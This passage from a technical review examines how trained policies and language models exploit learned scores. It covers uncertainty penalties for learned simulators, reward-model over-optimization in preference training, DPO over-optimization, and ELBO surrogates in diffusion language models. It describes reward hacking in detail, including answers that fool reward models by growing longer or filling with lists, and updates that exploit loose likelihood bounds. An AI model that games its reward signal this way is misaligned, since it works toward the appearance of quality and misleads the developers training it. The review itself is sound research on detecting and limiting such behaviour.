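|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
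| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the networks' predicted deviations with their disagreement, was the best or tied for best in every column. On Half Cheetah, the three better estimates all became less reliable on policies that exploited the simulator, which are the policies a penalty is meant to discourage. The estimates remained reliable on Hopper.

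MOPO's proof requires the error estimate to be large enough, which even a high rank correlation would not show. Large errors came in isolated spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could flag them. The ensemble standard deviation was higher on a step with one of the worst 1 percent of errors than on an ordinary step 93 percent of the time. But such steps are rare, and the average precision was only 0.25, so most flagged steps were false alarms.

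The estimates detected simulator errors better than they detected distance from the recordings. This is an advantage over penalizing everything unfamiliar, because a simulator can be accurate far from its data, and a policy can benefit from those predictions.

### Failure with a perfect simulator

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether simulator errors are the whole problem by replacing the learned simulator with the real environment and leaving everything else unchanged. The uncertainty is then zero, so all penalties vanish and the methods that rely on them become identical. The next table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, the strongest such method at the time, and for RAVL, Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy.

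| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, perfect simulator | RAVL, perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is the short rollouts, which developers had introduced to limit simulator errors. Training updates the value function toward

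$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Some states are reachable only on the last step of a rollout. They appear in the data as $s'$ but never as $s$, so training uses their values without ever correcting them. If one of these values happens to be too high, the policy heads toward that state, and the error spreads to the states before it. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem.

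The inflated values did not come from false rewards in the simulator. On Walker2d, simulated rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the value estimates, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than rewards in the real environment. In a simple two-dimensional environment, correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, restored good performance.

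This also explains why the failure does not contradict MOPO's theorem, which guarantees an optimal policy when the simulator is perfect and $u$ is zero. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy over full episodes, but MOPO trains on rollouts of a few steps.

RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for $s'$. The estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so the method is most pessimistic there. It doesn't penalize the simulator's uncertainty, yet with a learned simulator it roughly matched the best earlier methods. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties had worked largely by accident. Simulator uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie.

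The policy still exploits an error in these runs, but the error is in the value function, so the result doesn't show that simulators are safe to optimize against. Sims and colleagues note that learned simulators are very accurate on these benchmarks and that both problems could occur together elsewhere. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOReL's developers say it does not need severely shortened rollouts, so the finding may also apply less to that method.

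### Long rollouts and no penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and uses one of them for each simulated rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from experience which of many possible environments it is in.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The networks disagree strongly about the second, so a large penalty makes the policy play the first machine forever. NEUBAY's policy tries the second machine and keeps whichever pays better. It loses little if the second machine is bad and gains a lot if it is good. This approach is suitable when a few mistakes after deployment are acceptable, and for safety-critical uses they suggest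 bringing the penalty back.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout, but it stops only when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings, and it applies no penalty at that point. Rollouts commonly last for hundreds of steps. This reduces the problem that Sims and colleagues found, because the value at the end of an $H$-step rollout is weighted by only $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Ni and colleagues also tested a more cautious stopping threshold, the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recordings. This lowered the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5 and caused value estimates to rise far above the actual returns.

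They also added a penalty to NEUBAY, scaled by the average disagreement in the recordings.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

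The comparison favors the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. A penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one Hopper dataset and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human recordings of a hand turning a pen, but each dataset needed a different penalty weight.

Pessimistic methods that use a learned simulator remain competitive. The best of them outscores NEUBAY by 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL, and 64.9 to 28.8 on the full AntMaze set. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets and did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate variety. It was weaker when the data covered only a narrow range of behavior.

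Other recent work also changes how developers use the simulator. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) predicts the result of several actions at once, so a long rollout needs fewer predictions. It reports the best results so far on long robot manipulation tasks, using around 100 million recorded steps. A single penalty weight needs careful tuning and may restrict exploration, so *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOPO's estimate but trains a set of policies with different degrees of caution. It chooses among them once the agent can collect new experience.

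### What a penalty needs in order to work

A useful penalty has to be large where the simulator is wrong and small where it is right. MOPO's assumption only requires the penalty to be high enough, and since total variation distance never exceeds 1, setting $u=1$ everywhere satisfies it. But if episodes never end early, this subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the policy that best exploits the simulator still ranks first. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem would then allow a shortfall of 19,800 on a return that can't exceed 100.

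It also has to do this where optimization leads the policy. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), which studies learning from expert demonstrations, found that greater disagreement generally meant greater error near the demonstrations, but that the relationship was weaker farther away and sometimes reversed. We can therefore learn little about how an estimate will behave after training by checking it on held-back recordings. Lu and colleagues' replay of exploiting policies is a better test, but it requires the real environment.

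The penalty's scale is also hard to set because the same amount of disagreement can indicate different amounts of error on different tasks. *UNIQ* (2026) adjusts for this with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses observed errors to set the scale of an uncertainty estimate. Standard guarantees for such methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration data, but training may push the policy toward cases that do not. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a penalty near the data and stops rollouts early if they leave that region. Its guarantee still assumes that the penalty near the data is at least as large as the error there.

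Finally, the simulator's error has to be causing the failure. Developers can test this by comparing simulated and real rewards for the same actions if the real environment is available. If they have only the recordings, they can still check whether value estimates exceed the largest total the simulated rewards could reach. If so, the problem is in the value function, and a more accurate simulator could make the results worse by removing the penalty that was hiding it.

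## Ensembles of reward models in preference training

Asking people to judge every answer a language model writes during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers collect comparisons once and use them to train a reward model, a network that learns to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The reward model is then frozen, and reinforcement learning against it can exploit its mistakes, much as a policy exploits the mistakes in a learned simulator. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, and it is the best-measured case of a language model exploiting a learned score.

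### A true score that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

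They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning with PPO changes the model itself. For both, they measured the distance $d$ from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. The gold score $R$, set to zero for the starting model, closely followed

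$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n with the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$ when $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers increases $d$ to 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 0.66. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and falls to 0.8 by $d=10$. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ as the gold score fell.

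Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results with 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average curve neatly, though, and the proxy's top answer out of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55.

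Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from short answers that longer is better and apply the rule to answers that are already far too long. They draw this conclusion because random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the true score, which would therefore keep rising.

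Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization. Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The experiment also leaves out errors in the standard used as truth, such as people preferring answers that only look right.

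### How far the preference data can take a model

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and focused on the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers.

They also prove a limit for a simplified case in which the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting model, the average gain in gold score is at most

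$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln(pM)$, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit.

More data raises this limit very slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises it by 37 percent, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. When the labels had no noise, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the measured peaks. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The theorem limits the possible gain but doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its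 peak.

### Five reward models instead of one

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ for an answer:

$$\text{mean: }\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \text{worst case: }\min_i R_i,\qquad \text{variance penalty: }\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

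The variance penalty resembles MOPO's uncertainty penalty for learned simulators. The table applies each rule to three invented answers, with five reward models and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 0.7 | 0.7 from every model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.5 | 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
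| Overrated by every model | 0.5 | 2.0 from every model | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first, but the two cautious rules correctly rank the first higher. All three rules score the third answer far above the other two.

In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled answers to 46,000 prompts. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, but with different random seeds. In half of the tests, they flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

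With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious rule showed any over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. This penalty did not noticeably lower the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a penalty 20 times as strong, which greatly reduced performance.

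Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized the mean, but only by about 20 percent with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently favored answers that some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this.

### Errors that all the members share

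Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether the members of such ensembles differ enough. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. People provided the preference labels for the two main tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

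The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged once optimization had changed the answers. When two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed were more alike and tended to overrate the same answers.

Pretraining seeds also mattered when Eisenstein and colleagues combined the reward models in ensembles of five. The table gives results for best-of-n summaries chosen using the mean score from the largest of these models. It shows how often an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting model.

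| Reward | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3 |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

The ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' experiments differed only in fine-tuning, so a more varied ensemble might have done even better there. But the cautious rules had less of an advantage here. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the worst case generally did less well.

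In reinforcement learning, the score given by the larger model sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more over-optimization.

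Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared errors that combining their scores did not remove. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the data contained lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50 percent of answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When training rewarded factual accuracy in news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

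Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for answers that are hard to rank, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### What disagreement cannot detect

A short proof in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why shared errors are undetectable from the scores alone. Leaving aside constant offsets for each prompt, write model $j$'s score for an answer as its true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies between answers,

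$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h).$$

Suppose every reward model overrates long answers by $h$. The scores would be identical if long answers were better by $h$ and the models rated them correctly. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these cases, so detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the kinds of error that can occur.

Disagreement can even be lowest when the risk is highest. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, then

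$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J},\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

With five models and $\sigma^2=1$, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts the disagreement from 0.80 to 0.08 but increases the variance of the mean's error from 0.20 to 0.92. A penalty on disagreement would therefore almost vanish even though the average score had become much less reliable.

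In one test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In the equal-variance formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent for the four models may be higher than 1.5, because the test measured their errors against another learned judge. A random error by that judge shifts all four measured errors equally, so it looks like a mistake the models share.

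They also compared ways of combining five models' scores on GSM8K, with 32 answers to choose from. Ensembles chose correct answers slightly more often than single models, but no rule clearly beat the plain mean. The highest-scoring rules solved only one more of the 120 test problems. The language model that wrote the answers was also very weak, and only about 3 percent of its answers were correct, so this is a poor test of small differences between rules.

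### Pessimism without an ensemble

Some recent methods use a warning sign other than disagreement between reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network's predictions are much worse for unusual answers than for familiar ones, so subtracting its prediction error from the reward discourages unusual answers.

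They tested the method with best-of-n sampling on tasks that have a correct answer, so they didn't need a gold model. The table shows the percent accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best, at 512 | MATH500: best, at 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
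| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where the network had seen similar problems. But on the other two tasks, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most ordinary answer worked better than combining the score with the penalty. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those tasks, and much of the benefit came from relying on it less.

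Because this penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, it can catch an error that a whole ensemble would share, if the overrated answer is unusual. It may miss shared errors on answers that look ordinary. For example, if 8 percent of the training answers contain a list, a single answer with a list is not unusual, so the penalty might not stop lists from spreading to half of all answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to remove shared errors from the reward model itself. Their Bayesian model builds each reward from a few non-negative factors, a structure meant to suppress misleading cues such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimization than with strong baselines. The method relies on the kind of assumption that Afrin and Shihab's proof allows, so its success depends on whether that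 assumption fits the errors that occur.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution and derives an adjusted reward from it. One common form of robust optimization replaces an uncertain reward $r$ with $-\tfrac1c\ln\mathbb E[e^{-cr}]$, where $c$ sets the degree of caution. If $r$ is normally distributed, this equals its mean minus $c/2$ times its variance, which is Coste and colleagues' penalty with $\lambda=c/2$. This gives the penalty a theoretical basis, but a distribution that comes from models with the same bias can still be narrow and centered on the wrong value.

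Any method that detects mistakes only through disagreement therefore cannot detect errors that all the reward models share. New human labels on the current model's answers can reveal some of these errors, though they would not correct the labelers' own mistakes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score. In the earlier example, two rounds would raise the score at $d=10$ from 0.8 to 3.6. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to $d$.

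### Over-optimization with exact likelihoods

The answers of a model trained with DPO can improve and then get worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$, the constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries against those in the dataset.

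With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ allowed the model to move far, the best results came after a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula.

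Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the trained model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison favoring the first over the second and one favoring the second over the first. If the starting model gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also does. The loss is therefore the same if each has a probability of 50 percent as if each has 0.5 percent and the third answer, which is not in the data, has the other 99 percent. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

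For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy at ranking pairs during training had little relation to the win rate. As the preferred answers became less likely, the win rate first improved and only later declined, so a fall in their likelihood does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

Ensembles can also make DPO more conservative. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains models on different subsets of the preference pairs, estimates the reward from each model, and uses the lowest estimate for each answer. This addresses errors due to limited data, but a bias shared by all the pairs would affect every subset.

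These results set a baseline for any claim that DPO exploits a likelihood surrogate. If a diffusion model's answers get worse after DPO with ELBOs in the margin, the decline by itself suggests exploitation only if it is clearly larger than the decline after exact DPO on the same pairs, at a similar distance from the starting model.

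## Whether ensembles and penalties would catch errors in a likelihood surrogate

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties treat disagreement between models as a sign of error. In learned simulators and reward models, this catches some errors but misses those the models share. The error in a likelihood surrogate comes instead from the variational gap, and the kinds of disagreement that take the least compute to measure are poor indicators of that gap.

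### Where the score comes from

| Setting | What training tries to raise | Does the scorer change during optimization? | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | Simulated return | No, until retraining | Running the policy in the real environment |
| Reward model | Predicted human preference | No, until retraining | New human judgements |
| Likelihood surrogate in online reinforcement learning | Reward of newly sampled answers | Yes, at every update | A better likelihood estimate for the same answers |
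| Likelihood surrogate in DPO | Margin between stored answers | Yes, at every update | A better likelihood estimate for the same answers |

In online reinforcement learning on math problems, a program checks answers that the model has written, so the reward doesn't depend on the likelihood estimate, though an error in that estimate can still misdirect an update. If an update lowers a wrong answer's ELBO by 10 nats without making the answer less likely, the model keeps writing that answer and the answer keeps scoring zero.

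DPO is closer to the older cases, in which a false prediction improves a simulated return. Its loss contains only stored labels and surrogate values, so widening the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood of a rejected answer directly improves the objective. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs could improve too, because developers compute it from the same ELBOs.

The comparison with ensembles fails even for DPO, because reward models in an ensemble all estimate the quality of an answer, while each language model has its own true likelihood for that answer. Two autoregressive models could give it exact log-probabilities of −60 and −75 without either being wrong.

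Agreement between networks doesn't show that their ELBOs are accurate either. If five masked models each give AA a probability of 0.49 along one order and 0.01 along the other, all five have an ELBO of −2.66, which is 1.27 nats too low. Averaging reward models can cancel some of their errors, but averaging exact ELBOs can't, because an exact ELBO is never too high.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses the lowest reward estimate from several DPO-trained models. This is a sensible precaution with exact likelihoods, but it can make matters worse with ELBOs, because one network with a loose bound would be enough to give an answer a falsely low reward.

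### Noise without a gap, and a gap without noise

A developer could instead estimate one network's ELBO several times and treat the spread of the estimates as uncertainty. Two versions of the two-token model show why this fails. Suppose the program hides either one token or both, with equal probability. If it hides both, it adds their log-probabilities, and if it hides one, it doubles that token's log-probability. The table gives the scores for the answer AA.

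| | Copying model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A with both tokens hidden (first, second) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Probability of A next to a visible A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Single estimates of the ELBO | −1.39 or −0.21 | Always −2.41 |
| Exact ELBO | −0.80 | −2.41 |
| True log-likelihood | −0.80 | −1.90 |
| Variational gap | 0 | 0.51 |

The copying model's estimates differ from one another by more than a nat, although its bound is exact. In the skewed model, every mask gives the same estimate. That estimate is half a nat too low because one order gives AA a probability of 0.27 and the other gives it 0.03.

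*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* found that, in real models, most of the spread in ELBO estimates comes from the random masking rate. Predictions get harder as more of the text is masked, and this would be true even if all orders agreed. A penalty on noisy ELBOs would therefore mostly reflect the masking rate.

More samples don't narrow the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood either. *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that uses less memory, allowing many more masks per answer. According to Pan and colleagues, the method does this by optimizing a lower bound on the ELBO, which is no closer to the likelihood than the ELBO is.

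*Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) derives improved variational bounds by changing the weight on each masking rate. Such bounds may be better for training a model on text, but reweighting can't measure disagreement between orders. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.3 has the same average log-probability at each masking rate as the skewed model, so the two get the same score under every reweighting, even though the probability of AA is 0.09 in the first model and 0.15 in the skewed one.

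### Disagreement between orders

The unmasking orders themselves form a more useful ensemble. Let $X=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\sigma)$ be the log-probability of an answer along a random order $\sigma$. The ELBO is the average of $X$, and the true log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average of $e^X$. Expanding that logarithm gives

$$\ln\mathbb{E}[e^X]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(X)+\tfrac16\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mathbb{E}[X])^3\big]+\cdots$$

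The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is about half the variance across orders when the differences between orders are small. Unlike agreement between networks, agreement among all the orders guarantees that the gap is zero.

If one order makes a two-token answer five times as probable as the other, half the variance is 0.32 and the true gap is 0.29. With probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, the log-probabilities are −0.71 and −4.61, so half the variance is 1.89, but the true gap is 1.27. Adding the next nonzero term of the series overcorrects to 0.70. Further terms don't help, because the series for two orders diverges when their probabilities differ by a factor of more than about 23, and here the factor is 49.

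Half the variance can also greatly underestimate the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely orders, of which 999 give an answer the same probability and one gives it a probability $e^{20}$ times higher. The gap is 13.1 nats, but half the variance is only 0.2. A random sample of 20 orders would miss the exceptional one 98 percent of the time, and the sampled orders would then all agree.

Long answers raise the same concern. Ivanov and colleagues' measurements of a block model suggest a gap of about 37 nats for 256 tokens. If the log-probabilities along different orders followed a normal distribution, half their variance would equal the gap, so their standard deviation would be about 8.6 nats. But the orders that contribute most to the likelihood would then lie about 8.6 standard deviations above the mean, where fewer than one order in $10^{17}$ falls. No feasible sample would contain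 such orders, so the estimate depends on an assumption about a part of the distribution that nobody can observe.

The measure is therefore better for tracking a trend than for estimating the size of the gap. With 20 orders, the standard error of the variance is about 32 percent for a single answer. Averaging over 100 similar answers reduces it to about 3 percent, which is small enough to detect a 10 percent rise.

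Short blocks allow an exact calculation. A prediction depends only on which tokens are visible, so orders that pass through the same partly masked text can share a network pass. A block of $n$ tokens has only $2^n-1$ such texts. Four tokens need 15 passes to cover their 24 orders, and eight tokens need 255 to cover their 40,320. A block of 32 tokens would need 4.3 billion passes, so this method isn't practical for the blocks that LLaDA2.0 uses.

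### Averaging several orders before taking the logarithm

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced a tighter kind of lower bound, the importance-weighted bound, for another type of generative model in 2016. For unmasking orders, it averages the probabilities along $K$ random orders and then takes the logarithm:

$$\mathcal L_K=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(y\mid\sigma_k)\right].$$

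With $K=1$, this bound is the ELBO. As $K$ grows, the bound rises toward the log-likelihood without exceeding it. In the example with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, the gap is 1.27 nats with one order, 0.64 with two, 0.22 with four and 0.07 with eight.

Using this bound in training would make the loophole less rewarding but would not remove it, because $\mathcal L_K$ is still a lower bound. An update that moves the two orders from 0.25 each to 0.49 and 0.01 lowers the ELBO by 1.27 nats but $\mathcal L_8$ by only 0.07.

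For a long answer, the improvement is much smaller. Under the normal distribution assumed above, 20 orders would recover about 13 of the 37 nats and 1,000 orders about 21. Each order takes 256 network passes. The bound is still useful as a check because, on average, the difference between $\mathcal L_K$ and the ELBO can't exceed the true gap, whereas half the variance could.

Replacing the orders with random-mask estimates of the ELBO would save computation, but the noise in those estimates is enough to make the bound invalid. In the copying model, exponentiating the estimates and averaging them gives 0.53, which is above the true probability of 0.45.

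*Informed Masking* uses importance weighting for a different purpose, to correct for hiding some tokens more often than others. This correction brings an estimate back to the ordinary ELBO but doesn't average over orders inside the logarithm. With it, average accuracy on MATH500 and Countdown changed by at most 1.1 points.

### The distance between an upper and a lower bound

If a valid upper bound lies close to the ELBO, the log-likelihood must be close to both. The full Rényi bound for a whole answer, $\frac1\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha X}]$, would work in principle. Jiang and colleagues express its distance from the log-likelihood as a multiple of a Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. When the two distributions differ only slightly, the distance between this bound and the ELBO is about $\alpha$ times the variational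 gap.

If an answer has probability 0.49 under one order and 0.01 under the other, its true probability is 0.25. With $\alpha=2$, the upper bound corresponds to a probability of 0.35 and the lower bound to 0.07. For long answers, however, the upper bound is even harder to estimate than the likelihood, because raising probabilities to a power gives still more weight to the rare orders under which the answer is highly probable.

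SPG avoids this problem by treating tokens separately, but its practical upper bound leaves out a constant, so the true likelihood need not lie between that bound and the ELBO. For the skewed model with $\alpha=1$, Wang and colleagues' two-token formula gives 0.12 and the ELBO corresponds to 0.09, but the true probability is 0.15. For the copying model, the formula gives 0.49 and the ELBO gives the correct 0.45. The distance between the two is therefore too small in the first case and suggests a nonexistent error in the second. Penalizing this distance would discourage the model from learning dependencies between tokens.

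### Uncertainty penalties in DPO

Researchers have already added uncertainty penalties to DPO, but to account for unreliable rewards. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract an uncertainty $u$ from each answer's reward, as many offline reinforcement learning methods do. Working through the usual derivation of DPO then gives the loss

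$$-\log\sigma\big(s+u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is the ordinary margin, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives a margin of the same form. It calls uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem and suggests ensembles as a practical heuristic.

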